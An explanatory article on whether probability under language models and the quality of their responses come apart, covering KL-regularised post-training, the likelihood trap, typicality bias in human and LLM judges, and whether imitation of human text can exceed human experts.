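# Likely human text and good answers: do they come apart as language models improve?

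## What are the two signals, and why would they agree?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of writing, most of it by people, until it predicts well how a passage continues. This produces a base model, which they adjust in post-training to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude went through both stages.

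Pretraining is based on plausibility, meaning how probable a response is as something people would write. Post-training aims at quality, meaning how good the response is by some stated standard, such as a correct answer, a won game or a reader's rating. Researchers have long used plausibility as a proxy for quality. This was reasonable while models wrote worse than people, because a model that wrote more like a person also wrote better. Models now outdo most people at many tasks, so it is no longer obvious that the probable answer is also the good one.

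### How a base model scores text

A model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it puts a probability on every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response then follows from the chain rule, as Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. For a prompt x and a response y made of T tokens:

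p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The chain rule is exact. A model that only ever predicts one token ahead still defines a probability for every complete essay or proof.

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a hypothetical base model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "Sydney" and 0.2 to "Melbourne". After any of these, it assigns 0.8 to a full stop. The response "Canberra." then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and "Sydney." has 0.24. For long texts these products become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the log-likelihood, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is −0.92 nats for "Canberra." and −1.43 nats for "Sydney."

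Log-likelihood has two quirks that affect comparisons between responses. First, each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long responses tend to score below short ones regardless of content. Many comparisons therefore use the average log-likelihood per token. Second, an answer's probability is divided among its possible wordings. If the model split its probability after "Canberra" evenly among four ways of finishing the sentence, each full sentence would have a probability of only 0.125. "Sydney." would then be the most likely single string, even though Canberra remained the most likely answer.

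Pretraining loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token on text outside the training set. If the real text read "Canberra.", the invented model's loss on those two tokens would be 0.92 / 2 = 0.46. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 1.6. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Loss also measures compression, because a good predictor can encode a text in fewer bits. For this reason, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, defines pretraining loss as a measure of how well raw pretrained models compress text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, both published their companies' loss curves with these essays.

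When the model generates text, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, where T now stands for the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the invented model's probability for "Canberra" rises from 0.5 to 0.66, and its probability for "Melbourne" falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Near 0, the model always produces "Canberra". Because the sampler adjusts the probabilities one token at a time, a low temperature does not guarantee the most likely whole response.

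### What counts as good

We write r(x, y) for the quality of response y to prompt x. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of chess models, uses a score of this kind and calls it a reward. A good deal depends on what the score measures, which the notation does not specify.

Sometimes r is correctness, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also be success in a task, which depends on what happens after the response, such as whether a program passes its tests or a move leads to a win. Or it can be quality as rated by a reader, or by a model standing in for one. The same text can score well on one of these standards and badly on another. "Canberra." is correct, but a reader who wanted some background may rate it below a friendly paragraph that gets the city's founding date wrong.

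Rated quality is the least reliable of these standards, because readers differ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Developers usually also train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which of two responses a reader would choose. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A high reward-model score is therefore indirect evidence of quality, since it predicts readers' choices, which are themselves an imperfect measure of quality.

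### How post-training mixes the two

A base model continues the text it is given, which may not produce an answer. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies "George W. Bush" and then continues with other officeholders, executive orders and calendar trivia, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Developers turn a base model into a post-trained one by training it on example answers and human preferences, and by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the model's own attempts.

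Much of the reinforcement learning aims, at least approximately, at one objective. Let p be the base model (in practice, often a version already trained on example answers) and π the model in training. The developer looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ p)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective back to optimal control theory. The divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), averages log(p/π) over text drawn from p, so it is large when π gives little probability to text that p often produces. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), averages log(π/p) over text drawn from π, so it is large when π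 often produces text that p makes improbable. The penalty above is reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction more mode-seeking. When π cannot match p exactly, minimising forward KL spreads π over everything p does, while minimising reverse KL tends to concentrate π on a few likely kinds of output.

For any β above 0 the objective has an exact solution:

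π*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In logarithms, the new log-likelihood is the old one plus r/β, minus a constant. Plausibility and quality therefore add, and β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a lower likelihood under the base model. If the base model makes one response ten times less probable than another, its reward must be higher by about 2.3β for the two to be equally probable under the new model.

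In the Australian example, suppose the reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for the other cities. With β at 1, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and with β at 0.5 it rises to 0.88. The base model has less influence as β shrinks towards 0. At β = 0 it has none, and Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward, even if many others are nearly as good. When β is above 0, a response that has zero probability under the base model stays at zero, however large its finite reward.

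*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that the same solution holds whether r comes from human preferences or from an automatic check. Fan adds that the algorithms used in practice only approximate the objective, so the formula describes the target of training better than it describes any finished model.

### Whose probability?

"Likely" can refer to at least three distributions: the real distribution of human text, which nobody can observe in full; the base model's estimate of it; and the post-trained model's distribution, which the reward has already shaped. Arguments about language models often switch between them. If a post-trained model gives good answers a high probability, that may show only that the training worked; it is not evidence that people would have written those answers. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*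 (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) measures probability under the model before alignment, and a test of plausibility must do the same.

The base model also differs from the real distribution in a way that directly affects quality. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide plausible strings into valid ones and errors. They assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors, and ask whether the base model will still generate some. Their proof uses the model's own probabilities to test validity: a string passes if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. They apply this test to an even mixture of real text and random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the test's misclassification rate, provided that possible errors far outnumber valid strings and the model is well calibrated.

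The base model will write falsehoods where their probability doesn't distinguish them from true statements. Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern predicts them and each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to make up at least a fifth of the birthdays. A false date can therefore have zero probability in the real text but a fair amount in the base model, while a post-trained model might answer "I don't know".

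But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce such falsehoods about facts that tend to recur in the training text, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic.

### Why they should agree, and why they might not

One reason to expect the two signals to agree is that most people, most of the time, are trying to write something true or useful, and other people copy, cite and correct what they write. People who know the capital of Australia all write "Canberra", while those who guess name several different cities. Tan and colleagues describe the older assumption in the field that text that is probable under a model of human writing should be more human-like, and that readers should therefore judge it to be better.

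A further reason is that predicting careful text well often requires getting the answer right. In such a text, the token after "17 × 24 =" is 408. A model could memorise that one product, but it cannot memorise them all, so a model that can multiply will have a lower loss on pages of arithmetic than one that has only learned what they look like. The same goes for the last step of a proof or the diagnosis at the end of a case report. To predict writing about the world well, a model has to represent a good deal of the world. Pachocki even says that the later methods of building AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from training the predictor.

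But pretraining doesn't reward quality as such. In Fan's derivation, the average loss on text from a source equals the source's entropy, the unpredictability that no model can reduce, plus the forward KL from the source to the model. The score r appears in neither term. A perfect model of human text would reproduce people's mistakes at the same rate as people make them. If three writers in ten say Sydney, three samples in ten will say Sydney. Whether this limits the quality that imitation can reach is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how one samples from the model.

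Loss also weighs every token equally, so a digit that decides whether a calculation is right counts no more than any other token. A page has far fewer such digits than choices between words like "but" and "however". Some excellent responses are things people would almost never have written. A proof that no mathematician had managed to find was improbable as human text, although a model that can follow mathematics may give each step a reasonable probability given the previous step.

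### Three ways of coming apart

"Likelihood and quality diverge" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another. The Australian example can illustrate them all.

- In ranking, the likelier of two responses is the worse one. If most people who wrote about Australia took Sydney for the capital, the base model would put "Sydney" first.
- In level, typical samples fall short of what the model could produce. The model in the example ranks "Canberra" first, and yet at a temperature of 1 half of its answers are wrong.
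- In trend, one measure improves while the other stands still. A newer model might raise the probability of the full stop from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts the loss on "Canberra." from 0.46 to 0.37, and still name the wrong city half the time.

The two failures also need different remedies, and the remedy for one can worsen the other. Lowering the temperature fixes a failure of level, because the model then outputs "Canberra" every time. When the ranking is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the results worse, because a model that output "Sydney" in most of its samples now outputs it in all of them. Only outside information about quality, such as a checker, a reward or a better-chosen prompt, can help when the ranking is wrong.

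A gap in trend can also open when a model's answers improve but its pretraining loss does not. The reward in the earlier example raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.5 to 0.88 and left the base model unchanged. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so the loss curve will not show any improvement that stage makes to the answers.

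## Do readers and automated judges prefer the more probable text?

People and language models acting as judges tend to prefer the more probable of two responses to the same prompt. But the most probable text is empty or repetitive, and it gets lower ratings. Judges may also prefer probable text partly because its wording is familiar, in which case their ratings measure plausibility as well as quality.

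### The likeliest text is often bad

Researchers first noticed this problem in machine translation. A translation system gives every possible translation a probability, and developers wanted to output the most probable one. There are too many to check, so they used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations and extends each of them token by token. Keeping more of them, called widening the beam, finds translations with higher probability, but beyond a certain width the translations scored worse on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched for the single most probable translation and found that it was often the empty string, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) recall in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*.

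An empty translation can be more probable than a good one even if the model rarely produces it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the text at once, and 0.7 to each token of a good 20-token translation. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is less than the empty translation's 0.001. But sampling from this model would produce an empty translation only about once in a thousand tries. The rest of the probability is spread over so many non-empty translations that none has much.

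Also in 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues found a similar failure in open-ended writing, where the most probable continuations were extremely repetitive. In both cases, ranking text by probability fails because the more probable text is worse.

Those studies looked at the top of the likelihood scale, but Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured the whole range in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the first 20 words of a news article and had it write continuations. They picked 100 that varied widely in log-likelihood, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Every continuation was 30 tokens long, so length could not distort the comparison.

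Ratings rose with log-likelihood until about −58 nats, or −1.9 nats per token, and then fell. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues call this fall at high likelihoods the likelihood trap. For one opening about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 nats was a jumble of names and letters, one at −86 read like ordinary prose, and one at −23 copied the opening word for word. The turning point is uncertain because each point on their curve averages only five sentences. Raters also agreed only weakly in a follow-up test, with a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

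Overall, fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples had a log-likelihood above the turning point, although for some openings the share was close to half. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 instead produced text that was too improbable, and it got the lowest ratings in a larger comparison of nearly 10,000 samples. Ratings improved when the sampler favoured likelier tokens, for example through a lower temperature or through nucleus sampling, which draws only from the likeliest tokens that together hold a chosen share of the probability. The model could therefore write better text than it typically did. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues blame the training objective, forward KL, which penalises a model heavily for missing good text but only lightly for adding bad text.

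Raters' preferences also depended on more than total likelihood. When the researchers paired continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with plain samples that had the same total log-likelihood, raters clearly preferred the continuations sampled at 0.7. The researchers suggest that a token-by-token sampler favours texts in which every token is fairly likely in its context, whereas a text with a high total can still contain a few very unlikely tokens among many likely ones. They also built a sampler that works on whole texts, but it did worse than the token-by-token methods. It draws from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power above 1 and rescales the results, and it discards everything beyond the turning point.

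### Why the likeliest sequence is untypical

Even a perfect model's most probable output can be atypical, as a biased coin shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of every flip. Its log-probability is 100 × ln 0.6, or −51.1 nats. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of 60 × ln 0.6 + 40 × ln 0.4, or −67.3 nats, which makes it 11 million times less probable. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly 60 heads is about 8%, while the chance of 100 heads is less than one in 10²².

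The entropy of the 100 flips, which is the average −log p of the sequences the coin produces, is also 67.3 nats. Most of these sequences have a −log p close to that average. The standard deviation is only 2 nats, so 100 heads, the most probable sequence, is about eight standard deviations away and would make a poor imitation of real flips.

Similarly, when people write, they mostly choose expected words but now and then an unexpected one. A text without surprises is therefore atypical, however probable it is. Meister and colleagues developed the expected-information hypothesis from this idea. They define the information content of a text as −log p, where p is its probability, and propose that text seems human-like when its information content is close to the entropy of natural language. Text is hard to process if it has much more information than that, and dull if it has much less.

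To test this, the researchers used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write stories from prompts, and generated stories with several methods, from always taking the most likely token to plain sampling. For each method, five annotators rated the fluency and naturalness of 200 examples. The researchers estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. The information content (negative log probability) of human stories and the top-rated machine stories clustered around this entropy. The worst-rated stories often had far lower information content, so they were too probable. The pattern remained when the researchers divided information content by story length. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy were also rated significantly higher on average than the others.

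Meister and colleagues treat human-likeness as necessary but not sufficient for quality, and the earlier ratings in Zhang and Duckworth's study support that caution. Plain samples lie near the entropy almost by definition, yet raters scored them lowest. Scores peaked at a log-likelihood that fewer than one sample in 200 reached, so the highest-rated texts were more probable than the hypothesis would suggest.

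The coin example doesn't explain the loops either. People hardly ever write the same sentence over and over, so a perfect model of human text would give such a passage almost no probability. When a model scores a loop highly, its estimate is wrong. Empty translations are similarly rare among human translations. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues cite an earlier translation study by Ott and colleagues, which traced the trap to bad examples in the training data and avoided it with a smaller, carefully checked dataset. The likelihood trap therefore has at least two causes. Better models and cleaner data can remove the loops, but the most probable text would still be unusually bland.

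### The trade-off in models trained on preferences

These experiments used models that had learned only to predict text. Tan and colleagues studied models that had then gone through training on human preferences, and found what they call a probability–quality trade-off. They derive it from the formula for the optimal post-trained model π*. For a fixed prompt x, taking logarithms gives

log π*(y | x) = log p(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

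Now draw N responses from π* and average both sides. When N is large, the average of log π* is almost certainly close to −H, where H is the entropy of π*, just as most runs of the coin come close to its entropy. Since Z(x) is also a constant,

average log p + (average r) / β ≈ log Z(x) − H

The right-hand side is the same for every large sample. The probability that the left-hand side differs from it by more than ε is at most V / (Nε²), where V is the variance of log π*. At β = 0.1, the left-hand side is the average log-likelihood under the base model plus ten times the average reward. If one collection of responses has an average log-likelihood of −60 nats and an average reward of 2, the total is −40. A collection with an average reward of 3 must then average −70 nats. That 10-nat drop makes a typical response about 22,000 times less probable under the base model.

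Tan and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for helpfulness. They generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. The reward model that had guided the training then scored each response. Average log-likelihood and average reward had a correlation of −0.93 across collections of responses, but the rank correlation between log-likelihood and reward was +0.38 among individual responses.

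This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern among individual cases flips when one compares group averages. Suppose one sampling setting yields two responses with log-likelihoods of −100 and −20 nats and rewards of 0 and 4, and another yields two with log-likelihoods of −110 and −30 nats and rewards of 1 and 5. Within each pair, the more probable response has the higher reward. But the first pair averages −60 nats and a reward of 2, while the second averages −70 nats and a reward of 3, so the less probable pair has the higher average reward. For choosing between two responses, the relevant correlation is the one among individual responses, and in this experiment more probable responses tended to have higher rewards.

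The trade-off also follows mostly from the definitions, because the derivation works for any reward. If r counted commas, average log-likelihood would trade off against the number of commas at the same rate. In a very large sample from one model, the average log-likelihood and the average reward are each close to a fixed value, so there is hardly any room to trade one for the other. Moving along the line requires changing the sampling settings, and then the responses no longer come from π*. Tan and colleagues extend their argument to some such changes, but only under simplifying assumptions that exclude temperature.

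Their experiments differ in how much evidence they add to the algebra. One used a model trained with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model, and calculated the reward from the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the base model's. That reward falls as the base model's probability rises, so the correlation of −0.97 was almost guaranteed. The Llama 2 experiment is better evidence because a separate model supplied the rewards, so the result could have been different. But the researchers produced its 50,000 collections by resampling the same 25 sets of responses, so the −0.93 in effect describes 25 settings of a single model.

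### Do readers reward familiar wording?

So far, ratings have stood in for quality. If readers give extra credit to predictable text, the ratings themselves contain some plausibility, and a correlation between the two signals is partly a correlation of plausibility with itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They point to research in psychology which found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They write the reward that annotators' choices imply as

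r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + noise

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and tested whether the response with the higher average log-likelihood per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. In their statistical model, the log-odds that annotators prefer one response to another equal α times the difference in average log-likelihood. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being preferred, so it would be preferred about 59% of the time.

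This effect is modest but clear and hardly depends on the choice of base model. Across all 28,283 pairs, with a statistical adjustment for correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested five smaller base models on four other preference datasets, and the preferred response was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This test is weaker because it did not hold correctness constant, and because GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

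The main doubt is whether α measures a bias. The HelpSteer test holds the prompt and the correctness rating constant, and averaging per token removes the automatic penalty on long responses, but clarity, organisation and completeness can still vary. The clearer of two correct explanations may well be both more helpful and easier to predict, and the estimate counts that as bias. The likelier response also won more often when the researchers measured likelihood with larger base models. Larger models' likelihoods may more closely track either readers' taste for the familiar or the quality of the writing. The 59% therefore mixes a taste for familiar wording with real differences in helpfulness, in unknown proportions.

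If some of this preference is bias, collecting more ratings will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve a preference that the annotators really have. A reward model trained on their choices would learn that preference, which may account for some of the +0.38 that Tan and colleagues found among individual responses.

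Training then amplifies the bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues put their expression for r into the formula for the optimal model and get

π*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among responses that are equally useful, the result is a power distribution. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a response that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they are for the average per token and the formula is for the whole response. This shift towards already probable outputs, known as sharpening, can help with reasoning problems, where probable answers are often correct. With jokes, it reduces variety. In one test, a model answered five requests for a joke about cars with the same joke about a fork in the road. This loss isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and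 Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models fine-tuned on examples can also end up more varied than their target.

### Automated judges lean further

Developers now leave much of the rating to language models, because human ratings are slow and expensive. These judges favour predictable text more strongly than people do. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human experts on summaries of 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems. For each kind of judge, the study grouped the summaries by score and computed each group's average perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. The figures for coherence, from the second-lowest score to the highest, were as follows.

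| Coherence score | Summary perplexity, scored by GPT-4 | Summary perplexity, scored by experts | Article perplexity, scored by GPT-4 | Article perplexity, scored by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The experts also gave more predictable summaries higher scores, but the difference in perplexity between scores of 2 and 5 was only 0.44. For GPT-4 it was 2.81, more than six times as large. The contrast is clearer in the last two columns, which use the perplexity of the original article. That has little bearing on whether a summary is coherent, and the experts' scores showed no relation to it, but GPT-4 still gave better scores to summaries of predictable articles. Both judges scored the same summaries, so real differences in quality cannot easily explain the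 gap, unless GPT-4 noticed merits that the experts missed.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made a similar comparison using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and checked how often each judge chose the more predictable answer. Four of the six judges in the main test, all open models such as Vicuna-13B, favoured predictable answers more strongly than the human voters did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. For most judges, it made no difference whether they had written the answer themselves.

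This could explain the well-known tendency of automated judges to overrate their own answers. GPT-4's verdict matched that of human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, so a judge that favors predictable text would also tend to favor its own answers. Wataoka and colleagues could not test this on GPT-4 because they had no access to its perplexities.

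Other results suggest that predictability explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter judge choose between answers in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge chose an English answer more often when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

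Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, held correctness constant more strictly than the other studies. They asked 12 models to judge whether answers met requirements that a program could check, such as passing a particular software test. Among answers that had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own and how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On programming problems, eight judges were significantly more lenient towards their own answers. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models, although this compares small error rates, since 97% of its verdicts were right. On simple formatting instructions, the effect was much weaker and was significant for only two judges. Self-preference was also related to how well a judge could recognise its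 own output, so recognition may matter as well as predictability.

The perplexities in Stureborg et al. and Wataoka et al. measure how predictable a text is to a post-trained model, often the judge itself, rather than how plausible it is as human writing. A judge that favours its own style may be favouring text that few people would write. Even so, if developers use such a judge to score or train a similar model, the ratings will seem to confirm that probable text is good text, much as they would if the judge favoured plausible text. Pombal et al. reduced self-preference by combining judges from different model families but did not eliminate it.

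### When readers prefer the less human-like answer

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found in *HumT DumT* that readers prefer model responses that sound less like a person, although a preference for typical text might suggest otherwise. They measured human-like tone by using GPT-2 to compare the probability of a text after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said". "Hello!" scores high on this measure and computer code scores low. The measure matched four annotators' judgments of human-like tone in sample texts.

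The researchers applied it to more than 400,000 examples, including five datasets of choices between responses to the same prompt. People made the choices in four of these, and GPT-4 made them in the fifth. On average, the preferred responses had a less human-like tone. For example, a model with a human-like tone might say that it is happy to help and pretty sure that the capital of Malawi is Lilongwe, while a less human-like answer would just name the city. In a user study, participants felt that phrases such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative, and that it could be misleading for a machine to claim to imagine a feeling.

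The comparison holds the prompt constant but does not control for the length or content of the responses. Texts with a human-like tone tended to be shorter and less analytical, so some of the preference may be for fuller answers rather than an impersonal tone.

Readers don't always prefer human-written text either. In Meister and colleagues' story experiment, annotators ranked the human-written story first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%. In the remaining 37%, they preferred at least one story by a small GPT-2 model.

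The result on tone is compatible with typicality bias because the two studies use "human-like" in different senses. Cheng and colleagues measure whether a text sounds like a particular person talking, whereas plausibility covers everything people write, including encyclopedias, manuals and news reports. In their study, ordinary web pages scored lower on human-like tone than language model output did, and base models learn largely from web pages. The plain sentence "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" therefore sounds less like a person talking than the chatty reply does, but it may well be the more probable text.

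## Can a model trained to imitate people outperform them?

A base model learns only from what people wrote, but it can outperform every one of them if they make different mistakes, if they mostly write about what they know, or if the model can combine facts that no single person had put together. But if most of them make the same mistake, choosing the most likely answer can make the model worse than the people it imitates.

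### The ceiling argument

Pretraining rewards a model only for matching human text, so an ideal base model would give good and bad answers as often as people do. More data and larger models bring a real model closer to this ideal, but the loss doesn't reward surpassing it. A real model also makes errors of its own, and the loss doesn't steer those errors toward better answers. So for any prompt, the model's answers should on average be as good as what people would write, and the best of those people must be at least that good.

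Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. Reinforcement learning has a definition of the right thing to do, so people can check a system's actions against it. Sutton said language models have no such ground truth because they do not predict what will happen after they respond. Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Pretraining does supply a kind of ground truth, since the text shows which word came next, but not whether the sentence was correct.

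Crouse (2025) reported in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* that Sutton and David Silver, another reinforcement-learning researcher, had also argued that AI systems will soon have little more to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and programming. This could be true even if imitation had no ceiling, because it concerns how much is left to learn from human text. They propose that AI systems learn from their own experience instead. Programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves already do this, and the ceiling argument does not apply to them.

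### Two replies

Patel had put the ceiling argument to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in March 2023. Sutskever replied that if the model is smart enough, one can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. That person doesn't have to exist, because the model could extrapolate from people who do. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said the data of ordinary people. He argued that to predict their words well, a model has to understand what produced them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. It could then work out how someone with a different combination of traits would behave, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

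Sutskever's reply changes the prompt to ask how a person wiser than anyone alive would answer. The ceiling argument compares the model with people who would answer the same prompt, but the training data contains no answers from such a person. The training text therefore does not determine the right continuation, and the result depends on how the model generalises. Sutskever gave a reason to expect it to generalise well, but no evidence of how far it would.

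Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave another reply in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Someone can pick the primes 101 and 103, multiply them, and write down 10,403 followed by the two primes. To predict those primes, a model has to factor 10,403. If the primes are large, the model's task becomes practically impossible, though the writer's stays easy. Similarly, scientists write up results after running an experiment, while a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. People may also spend days on a passage that the model must predict in a fixed number of computing steps per word.

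Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to mistakes. To predict which errors a person will make, a model needs detailed information about that person, and probably the right answer too. He compared the model to an actress who plays someone by guessing that person's errors and then making them. Guessing correctly does not make her as error-prone as the person she plays.

Some commenters on the post accepted that pretraining keeps rewarding better prediction beyond human ability, but objected that this is weak evidence of how well any actual system will predict. Yudkowsky's own example shows the difference between what training rewards and what a system can do, since he said GPT would obviously fail to recover two primes of any significant size from their product. Others complained that the title makes a claim about what the models are, while the text supports only a claim about their training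 task.

Yudkowsky's argument is about ability inside the model, so it does not contradict the ceiling argument, which is about sampled output. An actress who perfectly plays a mediocre mathematician gives mediocre answers, even if she could give better ones in another role. Sutskever's claim was about both, since he expected that a suitable request would get the model to use its ability in its output.

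### Ability that the output hides

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that imitates weak players still contains the knowledge needed to play well. The paper studies Maia-2, a model trained to predict human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. Setting the rating low makes Maia-2 reproduce beginners' mistakes. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a serious blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones.

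The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns this activity into a move. With the rating set below 1200, Maia-2 had found the best move 14.4% of the time. With retrained output layers, it found the best move 82.8% of the time on positions not used in the retraining.

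So the model still had the information needed for good moves when it played badly. However, the researchers had chosen positions that Maia-2 already solved at a high rating, and they used the best moves as training targets. They also trained a separate output layer for each concept, and these layers lost much of their advantage in positions that involved other concepts. The experiment supports the actress analogy up to the level of the stronger players whom Maia-2 imitates, but does not test whether the model has any ability beyond theirs.

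### Averaging and voting

Whether the output itself can exceed the sources depends on how the training text was made and how one samples from the model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who did the chess study that introduced the term transcendence, worked this out for an idealised case. There are k experts, and each answers the same range of questions equally often. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y | x). A model with unlimited data and capacity learns their average:

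f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k

The expected reward is a sum of the rewards of the possible answers, each multiplied by its probability. It therefore averages in the same way:

R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k

In this setting, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 provably cannot beat the best expert, because its expected performance is an average of the experts' performance, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

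Lowering the temperature changes the distribution, so the theorem no longer applies. Near a temperature of 0, the model gives whichever answer has the highest average probability, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model outperforms the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if this answer earns a higher expected reward than the best expert.

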